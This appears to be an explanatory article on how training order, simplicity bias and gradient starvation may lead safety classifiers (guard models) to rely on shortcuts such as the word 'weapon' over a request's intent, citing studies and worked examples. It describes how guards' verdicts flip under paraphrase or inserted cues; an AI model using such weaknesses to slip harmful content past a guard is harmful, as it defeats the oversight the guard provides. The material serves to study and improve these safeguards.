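# Does Training Order Determine Which Shortcuts a Safety Classifier Learns?

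## Safety classifiers, shortcuts and the meanings of training order

A safety classifier, or guard model, labels a prompt or a response as harmful or harmless. It usually screens what users send to a language model or what the language model writes. Developers train it on labeled examples. In such data the label often goes along with something incidental, such as a particular word, and a classifier can score well by relying on that. Which features it relies on depends on what the training data contain, and may also depend on the order of the examples during training.

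### What a guard model takes in and puts out

Most guard models are fairly small language models. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) puts the current generation between 1 and 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that make up a network), though smaller ones exist. They take a prompt as input, sometimes with a response and often with a written list of hazards, and output a verdict.

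Qwen3Guard, a family of guards from the developers of the Qwen language models, is a typical case. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the model reads a description of the task, the safety policy and the conversation. It then writes "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", and a category such as violence or self-harm. The application around the guard can use this verdict to block the request, log it, or pass it to a person.

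Training has two steps. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue its training on labelled prompts or prompt-response pairs. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as the usual way to build guards. The Qwen team fine-tuned models that could already follow instructions, using more than 1.19 million samples, some with human labels and some synthetic. Before fine-tuning begins, the network already represents individual words and probably a good deal about what a speaker wants. Fine-tuning then largely determines which of these features the guard's verdict depends on.

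### A word that goes with the label

Suppose a developer trains a classifier for harmful requests on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. The word "weapon" appears in 450 of the 500 harmful requests ("How do I get a weapon past airport security?") and in 50 of the 500 harmless ones ("Which weapon did Roman foot soldiers carry?").

A request is harmful because of what the person is trying to do. That intent is the core feature, a property of the input that determines the correct label even in new settings. The word "weapon" is a shortcut, or spurious feature, which correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. The 50 harmless requests with the word and the 50 harmful requests without it are the minority examples, in which the shortcut predicts the wrong label.

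A classifier that relied only on the word would get 900 of the 1,000 right. It would also score about 90% on a test set from the same source, which looks good. If it screened messages to a history tutor, it would block many ordinary questions, because students there mention weapons all the time and almost never mean harm. Shortcuts fail under this kind of difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use, which is called a distribution shift.

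An ordinary test set cannot reveal the problem in advance. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) showed this with a toy task in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. At least three rules solve both that task and a test set with the same layout, because the network can go by shape, the number of white pixels, or location. The network had learned location, so its accuracy fell to chance when the objects moved.

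A tenth of the examples in the "weapon" data contradict the shortcut, so it is reasonable to ask whether it matters when the classifier sees them during training. The stars and moons data had no such counterexamples, because location predicted the label perfectly.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, separates correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. The link between "weapon" and the harmful label is probably a mix of both kinds. People planning violence do ask about weapons, and developers can then strengthen the link through the data they add. The Qwen team, for example, covered its hazard categories by having a language model write prompts around chosen keywords, such as "bomb" and "TNT" for explosives. The team also generated pairs with similar wording, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so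 that the guard would not treat the verb as a sign of harm. Within that pair, "make" doesn't predict the label, but "bomb" still predicts it perfectly.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes a more demanding kind of pair. For each harmful subcategory, the developers generated a harmless twin that keeps the topic and alarming vocabulary and changes only the intent. These twins are minority examples in the terms used here. The developers made them because journalism, teaching and legal analysis also discuss weapons, fraud and malware, and a guard that relies on keywords refuses legitimate users in those fields.

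### Measuring reliance on a shortcut

Shortcut reliance is how much a model's predictions change when only the shortcut changes. A counterfactual test measures this by altering the shortcut in each text, keeping the meaning the same, and counting how many verdicts change.

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, ran this test on classifiers of toxic comments. A baseline model gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. They measured the average gap |f(x) − f(x′)|, where f is the model's score between 0 and 1, x is the original text and x′ is the altered text. This gap is a finer measure than a count of changed verdicts. If deleting "weapon" lowers a score from 0.95 to 0.60, the verdict stays "harmful" at a threshold of 0.5, but the gap is 0.35. Two training orders could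 therefore produce the same number of changed verdicts but different average gaps.

The test is easy to get wrong because the swap sometimes changes the right answer, in which case a changed verdict is not an error. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", where only the first is a common insult. Likewise, the verdict should change when "How do I build a weapon at home?" becomes "How do I build a table at home?" A fairer test of "weapon" puts the word where it is irrelevant, such as by adding "My last crossword answer was 'weapon'" to a request for a soup recipe.

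Even then, the classifier might react to any irrelevant sentence. To check for this, Feng and colleagues inserted both refusal phrases and control sentences, such as "The capital of France is Paris", and compared how often each changed a guard's verdict. Tests of single cues have found shortcuts in released guards, including the keywords studied in *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025).

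Two other common measures are less direct. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, had a language model reword responses without changing their meaning, and counted an original as flipped if at least one rewording changed the guard's verdict. The share of flipped originals measures sensitivity to phrasing in general, but it cannot identify the cue responsible, because a paraphrase changes many cues at once. Trying more paraphrases can also raise this share but never lower it.

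Image researchers often report accuracy on the worst group instead. *HSFM* (2026) uses this measure on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird images in which landbirds on water backgrounds and waterbirds on land backgrounds are the minority groups. The equivalent here would be accuracy on harmless requests that contain "weapon". Low accuracy would suggest that the classifier relies on the word, but it could also be low because those requests are harder to judge.

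### Loss, margin and gradient descent

The classifier computes a score s for each request, which is positive for "harmful" and negative for "harmless". Let y be +1 if the correct label is harmful and −1 if it is harmless. The margin m = y·s measures how strongly the model favours the correct label, and it is negative when the model favours the wrong one.

The loss turns the margin into a penalty. A standard choice is the logistic loss:

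log(1 + exp(−m))

At a margin of 0, where the model is undecided, the loss is about 0.69. At a margin of 3 it is about 0.05, and at −3 it is about 3.05. Confident mistakes therefore add a lot to the loss, while examples the model already gets right with some confidence add almost nothing.

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For every weight, the training program works out how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and then moves the weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, give the rule for a single example, which in words is:

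new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

The slope, or gradient, depends on the example and on all the current weights. The learning rate sets the size of the step. In practice, each step averages the slopes over a small batch of examples, and the program normally shuffles the training set before dividing it into batches.

Training order can matter because each example's update depends on the current weights. If each example always contributed the same step, the steps would add up to the same total in any order. With the logistic loss, an example pulls on its own score with strength 1/(1 + exp(m)), where m is its margin. This strength is 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.05 at 3 and about 0.95 at −3. The question about Roman soldiers, for example, has a negative margin once the network has learned to treat "weapon" as a sign of harm, so it pulls hard. Early in training, before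 the network has learned anything about the word, the same question pulls only about half as hard.

### Presentation order and learning order

Researchers use "order" in two senses. Presentation order, which the developer controls, is the order in which the model is trained on examples or datasets. A curriculum is a presentation order that follows a rule, usually from easy examples to hard ones. Staged training uses successive phases with different data or data mixtures.

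Learning order is the order in which the model comes to use features, whatever the presentation order. If a developer shuffles the 1,000 requests so that every batch holds roughly the same mixture, the network may still respond to "weapon" after fifty steps and to intent only after five hundred. A developer can also show the minority examples first, and the network may still pick up the word as soon as the other 900 arrive. A finding about one kind of order therefore doesn't automatically apply to the other. Showing that a change in presentation order alters what the network learns first requires a separate argument or experiment, and showing that what it learns first still matters at the end of training requires another.

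That last issue is path dependence, the degree to which a model's final behaviour depends on the route training took and not only on the data and architecture. The route includes the order of the examples, the random starting weights and any changes in the learning rate. With low path dependence, every reasonable order of the 1,000 requests leads to about the same reliance on "weapon", and a bad start does no lasting damage. If it is high, two runs on identical data can produce models that rely on the word to quite different degrees. Those models might even get the same score on an ordinary test set, because such a test doesn't distinguish a rule about intent from a rule about a word that usually accompanies it.

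### A comparison that isolates order

An experimenter can test this by training the classifier several times on the same examples, for the same number of steps and from the same starting weights. In one run the 900 majority examples come before the 100 minority examples, in another they come after, and in a third everything is shuffled. The experimenter then runs the counterfactual test for "weapon" on each finished model. Any difference beyond chance is an effect of presentation order.

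*A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) varies the order of data sources in instruction tuning (fine-tuning a language model to follow instructions). For each pair of sources, two runs used the same rows, number of steps and random seed, and differed only in which source came first. For one pair, training on the more helpful source last raised the score on a target task by 7.75 percentage points over a shuffled run.

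For the same pair, the order effect grew from 9.55 to 15.12 points under a constant learning rate. The likely reason is that the usual schedule reduces the step size towards the end of training, which weakens the influence of whatever comes last. If so, the order effect depends partly on the learning-rate schedule, and comparisons between orders should keep the schedule fixed. These scores on ordinary language tasks show that order can matter substantially in fine-tuning, but not whether it changes reliance on a shortcut.

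A single run per order is also weak evidence about the effect of order, because *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples* (2026) reports large differences in performance from reshuffling alone. With three seeds per order, *A helps B while B hurts A* could detect effects down to about 2 points, and it treats a result whose interval covers zero as unresolved. A null result on shortcut reliance should also be treated as unresolved.

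Staged training often departs from this design by changing the proportions of the data as well as the order. Suppose the developer trains a classifier on the original 1,000 requests and then, in a second phase, on 300 new harmless requests that all contain "weapon", and the classifier comes to rely less on the word. Minority examples have also gone from 10% of the data to about 31% (400 of 1,300), and that alone could explain the improvement. The proper control is a classifier trained on all 1,300 requests shuffled together.

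The proportions of examples in the training data can change a guard's verdicts. The Qwen team reports that doubling the share of safe examples made its guard more permissive on borderline cases, but a later passage of the same report describes the model with extra safe examples as stricter, so the direction of the change is unclear. A curriculum can also change these proportions. Stein and Raidl describe it as reweighting the training distribution over time, and unless the weights even out by the end, the model has seen some examples more than others.

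*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), a study of curricula in pretraining, separates the effect of data selection from the effect of order. The study took three curricula in which the model did best partway through training, collected the data used up to that point, shuffled them and trained again. Training on the shuffled subset beat random training on the full data. That gain came from selection, since the subset lacked the hardest texts. Training on the same subset in its curriculum order did better still, and only this additional gain came from order.

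## Why a network learns the simpler feature first

Networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn features that are easy to compute before harder ones, even when the training data is in random order, and they often keep relying on the easy features. Researchers call this simplicity bias. It matters for safety classifiers because a shortcut is usually easier to compute than the core feature.

### Where the idea comes from

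The idea took its current form in 2019 and 2020. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) trained a deep network to sort photographs from CIFAR, a standard set of small colour images, into two groups, and compared its predictions throughout training with those of shallower networks. Early on, a shallow network could account for almost everything the deep network had learned about the labels. The deep network then surpassed the shallow one without losing what the shallow one could do. The paper leaves open how to measure complexity, and suggests that the right measure may depend on the data, the architecture and even the starting weights.

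In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify by that feature, and they built datasets around this definition. If one class has positive values on a coordinate and the other has negative values, a single threshold is enough. If the classes alternate in five bands along the coordinate, the boundary needs four pieces.

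They then trained networks on data with one coordinate of the easy kind and 49 of the banded kind, where any single coordinate was enough to get every label right. To see which coordinates a network used, they shuffled the coordinates' values between test examples. Shuffling the easy coordinate reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the other 49 together did not affect it. The networks relied on the easy coordinate alone even when noise limited its accuracy to 95% and the banded coordinates still allowed 100%.

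An image version of the experiment joined a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset to a CIFAR photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, and the trained networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit. However, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same task, takes the top-ranked components of a trained network as its most important features, and finds that networks generally learn features of the photograph too. A network may therefore hold some information about the photograph even if swapping the photograph leaves its prediction unchanged.

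### What "simple" means

Simplicity can also be defined by how many inputs a feature involves, instead of by counting straight pieces. According to *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026), networks first use statistics of pairs of inputs and only later use correlations among larger groups, both in image classification and in next-word prediction. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes the same sequence in deep transformers, the type of network behind language models and most guards.

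A different approach asks how much work the network itself does to extract a feature. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, took 10,000 features from the end of an image classifier and tried to read each one from every earlier layer with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on that layer's output. Their score is:

complexity = 1 − average over layers of the information a probe recovers

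Colours such as grass green score low on complexity because they are readable almost from the network's first layer, while ears and other structured shapes score higher because they only become readable near the last. Simple features dominated early in training, and complex ones emerged gradually. Complex features also tended to matter less to the classifier's decisions.

They also found the features that mattered most became readable from earlier and earlier layers as training went on. Ease of extraction is therefore partly a result of training, and a feature could score as simple because the network has come to depend on it, rather than the reverse.

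Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, measure simplicity by description length. They treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest total message that conveys all the training labels:

total length = bits to describe the rule + bits to correct the rule's errors

The first term is fixed, and the second grows with the number of examples. In the "weapon" data, the word alone leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty per label, or 469 bits over 1,000 requests, while a perfect rule about intent leaves none. The intent rule therefore has the lower total only if describing it takes at most 469 bits more than describing the word rule. With 10,000 requests in the same proportions, that limit rises to about 4,690 bits. More data of the same kind can therefore move a network from a shortcut to the core feature, even if the training order and the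 share of minority examples stay the same.

Marty and colleagues tested this on digits that carried a misleading colour, and the networks switched features along the path the theory predicts. They also describe a second switch, in which enough data makes it worthwhile to learn complicated cues specific to the training sources. These cues also fail under distribution shift.

These measures can disagree. The rule "harmful if the message has more words from list A than from list B", with 200 words on each list, is linear but involves 400 inputs. The rule "harmful if exactly one of these two words appears" involves only two inputs, but no linear rule can express it. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several such notions and says they are not equivalent.

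*Position* (2026), an argument for studying training dynamics, raises the more basic doubt that networks may just favour patterns that occur very often in the data, and that simple patterns may be common because of nature or the way people collect data. *Representation biases* (2025) gives this some support, since making a feature more prevalent also changes which feature a network learns first. So saying that a network learned "the simpler feature" first explains little unless the measure of simplicity was fixed before anyone looked at the result.

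### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a feature that natural data usually mix. Predictivity is how often the feature points to the correct label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In the "weapon" data, the word's predictivity is 90%, and its availability depends on the network and on how the text represents the word.

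They generated data in which they could set the two separately. For each example, the program picks a label y, either +1 or −1. It then draws a shortcut value z_s and a core value z_c from bell curves centred on y·μ_s and y·μ_c, with a standard deviation of 1. The centres fix the predictivity: a centre of 1.28 makes the sign of the value match the label 90% of the time, and 1.04 makes it match 85% of the time. Finally, the program spreads both values over a 100-dimensional input:

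x = α_s · z_s · w_s + α_c · z_c · w_c

Here w_s and w_c are random directions, and the amplifications α_s and α_c control availability. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more available but no more informative.

To measure the result, they fed each trained network 900 probes that covered all combinations of z_s and z_c. Its reliance score is +1 if its decisions follow only the shortcut and −1 if they follow only the core feature. Some reliance on the shortcut can be right, because both features carry information. They therefore subtracted the score of the statistically optimal classifier:

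shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

In these experiments, the core feature was always 90% predictive, and each network trained on 3,200 examples. When the shortcut was equally predictive but more amplified, networks favoured it. With enough amplification, they favoured it even when it was less predictive, and one network ended with a shortcut bias of 0.53. When the shortcut is 85% predictive, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut. With an 85% predictive shortcut and an amplification ratio of 64, the bias grew with the number of layers.

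Linear networks were nearly unbiased on the same kind of data. The bias appeared in networks with a single hidden layer (a layer of units between input and output) and a nonlinear activation function, which transforms each unit's value before the unit passes it on. The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero.

The effect also appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and made the circle larger. With the circle's feature four times as available as the square's, a standard image network favoured it even when it was less predictive. On photographs of birds, shrinking the visible background or removing its colour made networks rely more on the bird.

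They also proved a version of the result for very wide networks with one hidden layer. In the linear case, amplification doesn't make the network more sensitive to one feature than the other. In the ReLU case, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product α·μ. When the shortcut is 85% predictive and the core feature is 90% predictive, the network is more sensitive to the shortcut once the shortcut's amplification exceeds about 1.24 times the core feature's. The theorem gives only the direction of the bias, and its proof approximates the ReLU network and assumes the examples of each class lie very close together.

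However, linear models can also learn spurious correlations. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, proved that plain linear regression learns none on average, but that it does learn them when a penalty on large weights is added. Developers use such penalties because they often improve test scores. Under the paper's assumptions, the penalty that gives the best ordinary test score also makes the model rely on the spurious feature. A two-layer ReLU network relied on the spurious feature with almost no penalty. Bombari and Mondelli attribute this to the network's nonlinearity, which they proved acts like a built-in penalty in a simplified wide network.

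### The kernel account

Hermann and colleagues measured networks after training. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, also ask how fast a network learns each feature. They use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a table with one entry for each pair of training examples. Each entry measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on the other. The entry for two requests that both contain "weapon" would probably be large, because a step that raises the score of one also raises the score of the other.

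This table splits into independent components, called eigenfunctions. Each is a pattern of outputs over the data, such as "high on every request with 'weapon' and low on the rest". Each has an eigenvalue λ, which is large if many examples push the network in that direction together. For a very wide network trained on squared error, the following holds for every component:

error left after time t = exp(−η·λ·t) × error at the start

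Here η is the learning rate. Suppose the keyword component has an eigenvalue of 10 and the intent component an eigenvalue of 1. By the time the keyword error has fallen to 1% of its starting value, 63% of the intent error remains.

Lim and colleagues argue that shortcuts get large eigenvalues because they organise the data into large clusters. In the "weapon" data, harmful requests with the word make up 45% of the examples, and those without it make up 5%. They prove that, for a linear network on data like this, directions pointing to larger clusters have larger eigenvalues if the cluster centres are about equally far from the origin.

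They also show that the large clusters keep more influence after training has converged. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from the origin, a cluster's influence on the output is:

influence = π / (v + π)

where π is the cluster's share of the data and v is the average spread within clusters. With v = 0.1, the 45% cluster gets an influence of 0.82 and the 5% cluster gets 0.33. With no spread, both get 1. So linear networks do have a shortcut bias when clusters are unequal and spread out. Hermann and colleagues did not see one in theory because they assumed a tiny spread and varied amplification, not cluster size.

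The second formula describes the solution that minimises the loss on the whole dataset. In this linear case, that solution does not depend on the path training takes. The network learns the shortcut first and also ends up giving it more influence, but both effects come from the size of the clusters, and the first does not cause the second. Finding that a network learns a feature early and that the feature dominates is therefore not, by itself, evidence of path dependence.

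The evidence from larger networks is thinner. Lim and colleagues measured how well the shortcut label and the true label each lined up with the top components after 1,000 updates. On digits with a misleading colour, the shortcut label lined up better by 0.098 ± 0.013 over five runs. On Waterbirds, its lead was 0.015 ± 0.045 with the usual classification loss, which is too noisy to be strong evidence. A run with squared error gave a clearer lead of 0.018 ± 0.008.

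#### A shortcut that arrives late

In one of their own experiments, the shortcut that dominated was the more predictive one, not the one the network learned first. They shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40% and trained an image network from random weights. Most of the birds in the training data are landbirds, and the network began by classifying every bird as a landbird. That constant answer was itself a shortcut, and it agrees with 78% of the labels. A rule based on the background agrees with 95%, but the network learned it later. Early in training, the network's predictions matched the true labels better than they matched the backgrounds, but by the end they were closer to the background rule.

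#### The starting weights

A feature's availability also depends on the network's earlier training. In another experiment, Lim and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs on the same data, in which 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. A network that started from random weights relied on colour. One that had first trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that includes cats and dogs, relied more on the kind of animal. *Representation biases* reports a weaker version of this effect, in which pretraining a network on the harder of two features narrowed the gap between them in its internal representation but did not close it.

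### Changing the activation function

If simplicity bias came from gradient descent alone, changing the architecture would not change which feature a network favours. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, tested this by replacing ReLU with learned activation functions. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function. An outer loop then adjusted the function's shape to raise accuracy on separate validation data, and the cycle repeated with fresh weights.

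Teney and colleagues used a ten-class version of the digit-and-photograph task. Both halves of each training image predicted the label, but only one half did in each of two test sets. The ReLU network scored at chance, 10%, when only the photograph was informative. They then fitted one activation function to favour digits and another to favour photographs, and each pushed the network towards the intended half. The training images and the optimiser were the same, so the preference must depend on how well the architecture suits a feature.

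This is good evidence that the bias isn't inherent to gradient descent, but the method is much weaker as a remedy. The outer loop needed validation images in which the digit was uninformative, so someone had to know the shortcut in advance. The networks had only one hidden layer of 32 units. Even with the activation function fitted to photographs, accuracy on the photograph stayed below that of a network trained on data where only the photograph mattered. With enough training steps, the network went back to relying mainly on the simple feature, so the result depended on stopping early. A guard developer who fine-tunes an existing language model also normally inherits its activation function.

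### Keywords and intent

By most of these measures, a keyword is simpler than intent. Spotting "weapon" requires one word of input, while judging what someone wants to do with a weapon requires several words and the relations between them. A linear rule over word counts can detect the word but is less reliable for intent, because questions like "How do I get a weapon past airport security?" and "How does airport security find a weapon?" share most of their words and differ in intent. Each word's identity is also available at the network's first layer, while intent probably becomes readable only in later layers. Harmful requests often contain several alarming words at once, which may raise availability, as a larger circle did in the image experiments.

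*Position* cites work showing that language models' predictions follow the frequencies of single words very early in training, and that a part of the network that handles pairs of adjacent words also forms early. These results are about pretraining, however. By the time fine-tuning starts, a guard's last layers may already represent intent in an easily readable form, just as the ImageNet network already represented cats and dogs. That would shrink the keyword's head start, and for common kinds of request the guard might even learn to use intent first. It would probably help least with unusual or disguised requests, whose intent the pretrained network represents poorly.

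So a safety classifier will probably learn the keyword first even on shuffled data, with a lead that depends on the pretrained model. A developer could check this by testing the classifier every few steps on held-out requests of the same kinds. At the start, it would get about half of the majority examples and half of the minority examples right. If it learns the keyword first, its accuracy will rise on the majority examples and fall well below half on the minority examples. Its accuracy on the minority examples will recover only as it learns to use intent.

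## How a feature learned first slows the learning of others

Once a network gets most of its training examples right with one feature, those examples contribute little to further training, so the network learns other features more slowly. Researchers call this gradient starvation. It is a main reason to think learning order could affect the finished classifier, because a shortcut that the network learns first may slow its learning of the core feature until training ends.

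### The pull on each feature

With the logistic loss, an example's pull at margin m is 1/(1 + exp(m)), which equals 1 − σ(m), where σ is the sigmoid function that converts a score into a probability. The pull is therefore the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label.

Consider a classifier with only two features, a core feature c and a shortcut k. Each is +1 if it points to "harmful" and −1 if it points to "harmless". The score is:

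s = w_c · c + w_k · k

The core feature is always right, and the shortcut is right on 99% of the examples. The margin is then w_c + w_k on the majority examples and w_c − w_k on the 1% of minority examples. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the average pull, and an example counts as negative if the feature points to the wrong label:

pull on w_c = 0.99 · (1 − σ(w_c + w_k)) + 0.01 · (1 − σ(w_c − w_k))

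pull on w_k = 0.99 · (1 − σ(w_c + w_k)) − 0.01 · (1 − σ(w_c − w_k))

At the start both weights are 0, so every margin is 0. The pull on the core feature is 0.5 and the pull on the shortcut is 0.49, so this classifier would learn both at about the same speed. In a real network the shortcut is usually easier to extract. Suppose, then, that the network has learned it first, and that w_k has reached 4 while w_c is still near 0. The majority examples now have a margin of 4 and the minority examples a margin of −4. The pull on the core feature becomes:

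0.99 × 0.018 + 0.01 × 0.982 ≈ 0.028

That is about 18 times smaller than at the start, although the core feature is as informative as before. Minority examples make up only 1% of the data but account for over a third of the remaining pull, because each pulls about 55 times as hard as a majority example.

In this example, the severity of starvation depends on q, the share of minority examples. The minority examples push the shortcut's weight down, and they balance the majority when that weight reaches about 4.6. The pull on the core feature then stops shrinking, at 2q(1 − q), or about 0.020. In the "weapon" data, where q is 10%, the shortcut's weight settles at 2.2 and the pull at 0.18, more than a third of its starting value. With no minority examples, the shortcut's weight keeps growing and the pull falls towards zero.

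The core feature eventually catches up. Once w_c has risen to 2 with w_k still at 4, the pull on the shortcut is negative, so w_k begins to fall.

The slowdown occurs with squared error as well as logistic loss. With squared error, a training example's pull is the gap between its margin and a target of 1, and in the case worked through above, the settled shortcut slows the core feature by the same factor of about 25. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026), whose theory uses squared error, describes a delay of this kind on coloured digits. The network learned the colour quickly, and the digit became the dominant feature only later.

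### From the first theorem to a formal definition

The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018). In the paper's setting, every example of one class contains a common feature, and only some also contain a rare one. Neither feature appears in the other class, so either one is enough to identify an example's class.

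There is a proven limit on how much the network learns about the rare feature. If training stops when the common feature alone gives a margin of M, the rare feature alone gives a margin of at most M times the fraction of the class that has it. Suppose the rare feature appears in 10% of the class and training stops at 99.99% confidence, which is a margin of 9.2. The network's confidence on an input with only the rare feature is then at most 72%. If the feature appears in 1% of the class, the limit is 52%, barely better than a guess.

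Part of this gap arises because a rare feature gets fewer updates. Starvation also contributes. Every training example with the rare feature contains the common one too, so the rare feature's updates weaken as the network learns the common feature.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also trained a network to tell cats from dogs after brightening the dog pictures and darkening the cat pictures. It scored 100% on test images altered in the same way and 43.2% on the originals. The network clearly relied on brightness, but we can't tell from the accuracies whether starvation was the reason, because a plain preference for simple features would give the same result.

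Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) formally defined the idea in *Gradient Starvation*. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 lowers the trained network's response to feature 2. They studied very wide networks, whose output is approximately linear in the weights, trained with the logistic loss and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). For these networks, they proved that starvation happens when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly in the training examples.

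*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) notes that the definition of starvation concerns the response at the end of training, and that the proof does not explicitly show gradients shrinking during training. As in the kernel account, the loss in this linear setting has a single minimum, so starvation in this formal sense can occur without any path dependence.

A small experiment by Pezeshki and colleagues shows that a few examples can change which features a network learns. They trained a network to separate two crescents of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. In the first version, the points that a straight line would have misclassified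 served as minority examples.

Longer training, weight decay and switching the optimiser to Adam all failed to restore the curve. Adam could in principle have helped, because it divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, which can offset uniformly weaker gradients.

### Spectral decoupling

The remedy that Pezeshki and colleagues propose, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the score itself:

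loss = log(1 + exp(−m)) + (κ/2) · s²

Here κ sets the strength of the penalty. The paper explains why the penalty should work by rewriting training as a set of equations with one variable for each example's pull. Under weight decay, each example's equation also contains the pulls of other examples that share its features, and stronger features count for more, so a strong feature affects the learning of a weak one. With the penalty on the score instead, the feature strengths cancel out, and each example's variable changes independently of the others.

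The penalty gives every example a best margin, beyond which extra confidence raises the penalty more than it lowers the classification loss. With κ = 0.1, this margin is about 1.6, so using the shortcut to reach a margin of 4 on the majority examples no longer lowers the total loss.

In the two-feature example, though, the penalty shrinks the shortcut's lead without strengthening the pull on the core feature. The shortcut's weight settles at about 1.6 instead of 4.6, so the core feature has less to overcome. Once the shortcut has settled, the pull on the core feature is 2q(1 − q) with or without the penalty.

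Pezeshki and colleagues tested spectral decoupling on coloured digits. The colour agreed with the label on 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. They also flipped a quarter of the labels, so a classifier that used only the shape could reach at most 75% accuracy. Test accuracy was 23.7% with standard training, 68.4% with spectral decoupling, and 73.0% for a network trained on grey images.

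The network trained with spectral decoupling had still learned the colour. On blank images that showed only the misleading colour, it scored 9.4%, the same as the standard network. But unlike the standard network, it was not completely confident in these wrong answers, so the shape could outweigh the colour when an image also contained a digit. The researchers chose the penalty strength using the test images, and present the result as evidence that the method can control which features a network learns, not as a fair estimate of accuracy on unseen data.

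Another test of spectral decoupling used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark. Blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images. The standard network got 40.35% accuracy on its worst group. Spectral decoupling raised this to 83.24% but lowered average accuracy by about three points. The improvement required a variant with four settings, which pulls the scores of each class towards a chosen target instead of towards zero.

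An independent test suggests that the method is hard to use against a strong shortcut. In *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*, Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2021) cut small squares out of 25% of the benign and 2.5% of the cancerous tissue images in a training set. In the test set, they cut squares out of every cancerous image and no benign ones. The simple penalty did not help. The variant with four settings raised accuracy from 75.2% to 83.7%, but only after extensive tuning on the test set, and small changes to the settings removed much of the gain.

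Networks trained with spectral decoupling did up to 9.5 points better than standard ones on medical images from outside the training hospitals, where the differences were subtler. So the method may be a reasonable default against moderate differences between sources. There is less reason to expect it to work against a known keyword in a guard's training data without examples that contradict the keyword, even if those examples are used only to choose the method's settings.

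### A proof for an easy shortcut and a harder core feature

The formal account of starvation treats the network as approximately linear in its weights, so the features it can use are fixed from the start. Real networks also have to build features during training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a case where building them is the hard part.

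An input is a list of d values, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they match, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) rule. Neither value alone predicts the label, so the network has to combine them. The third value is the shortcut, which equals the label except on minority examples, and the rest are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and trains on the logistic loss, with a fresh batch of examples at every step.

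Training goes through three phases:

- **Alignment.** This phase is very short. A hidden unit's weight on the shortcut may start with the opposite sign to the unit's output weight, in which case the unit votes the wrong way on most examples. Training soon brings the two signs into agreement.
- **Rapid growth.** The weights on the shortcut grow exponentially. The weights on the core feature also grow in proportion to their size, but they get a much smaller initial push, by a factor of about √d. Nothing suppresses them yet. By the end of this phase, the network's prediction is simply the third value.
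- **Suppression.** This phase takes up most of training. The majority examples have a large positive margin and the minority examples a negative margin of about the same size. The shortcut's growth slows because the majority examples are already right. The growth of the core feature shrinks roughly by a factor of exp(−margin), so it almost stops.

The theorem describes the network after about as many training steps as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. As d grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority examples and to 0 on the minority examples. The network has therefore learned nothing useful about XOR by this point.

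This result depends on the strong assumption that the share of minority examples is far below 1/log d, and so approaches zero as d grows. The proof needs this assumption only in its last phase. With a fixed share q, the minority examples would stop the shortcut's growth when the margin reached log((1 − q)/q), the same balance point as in the two-feature example.

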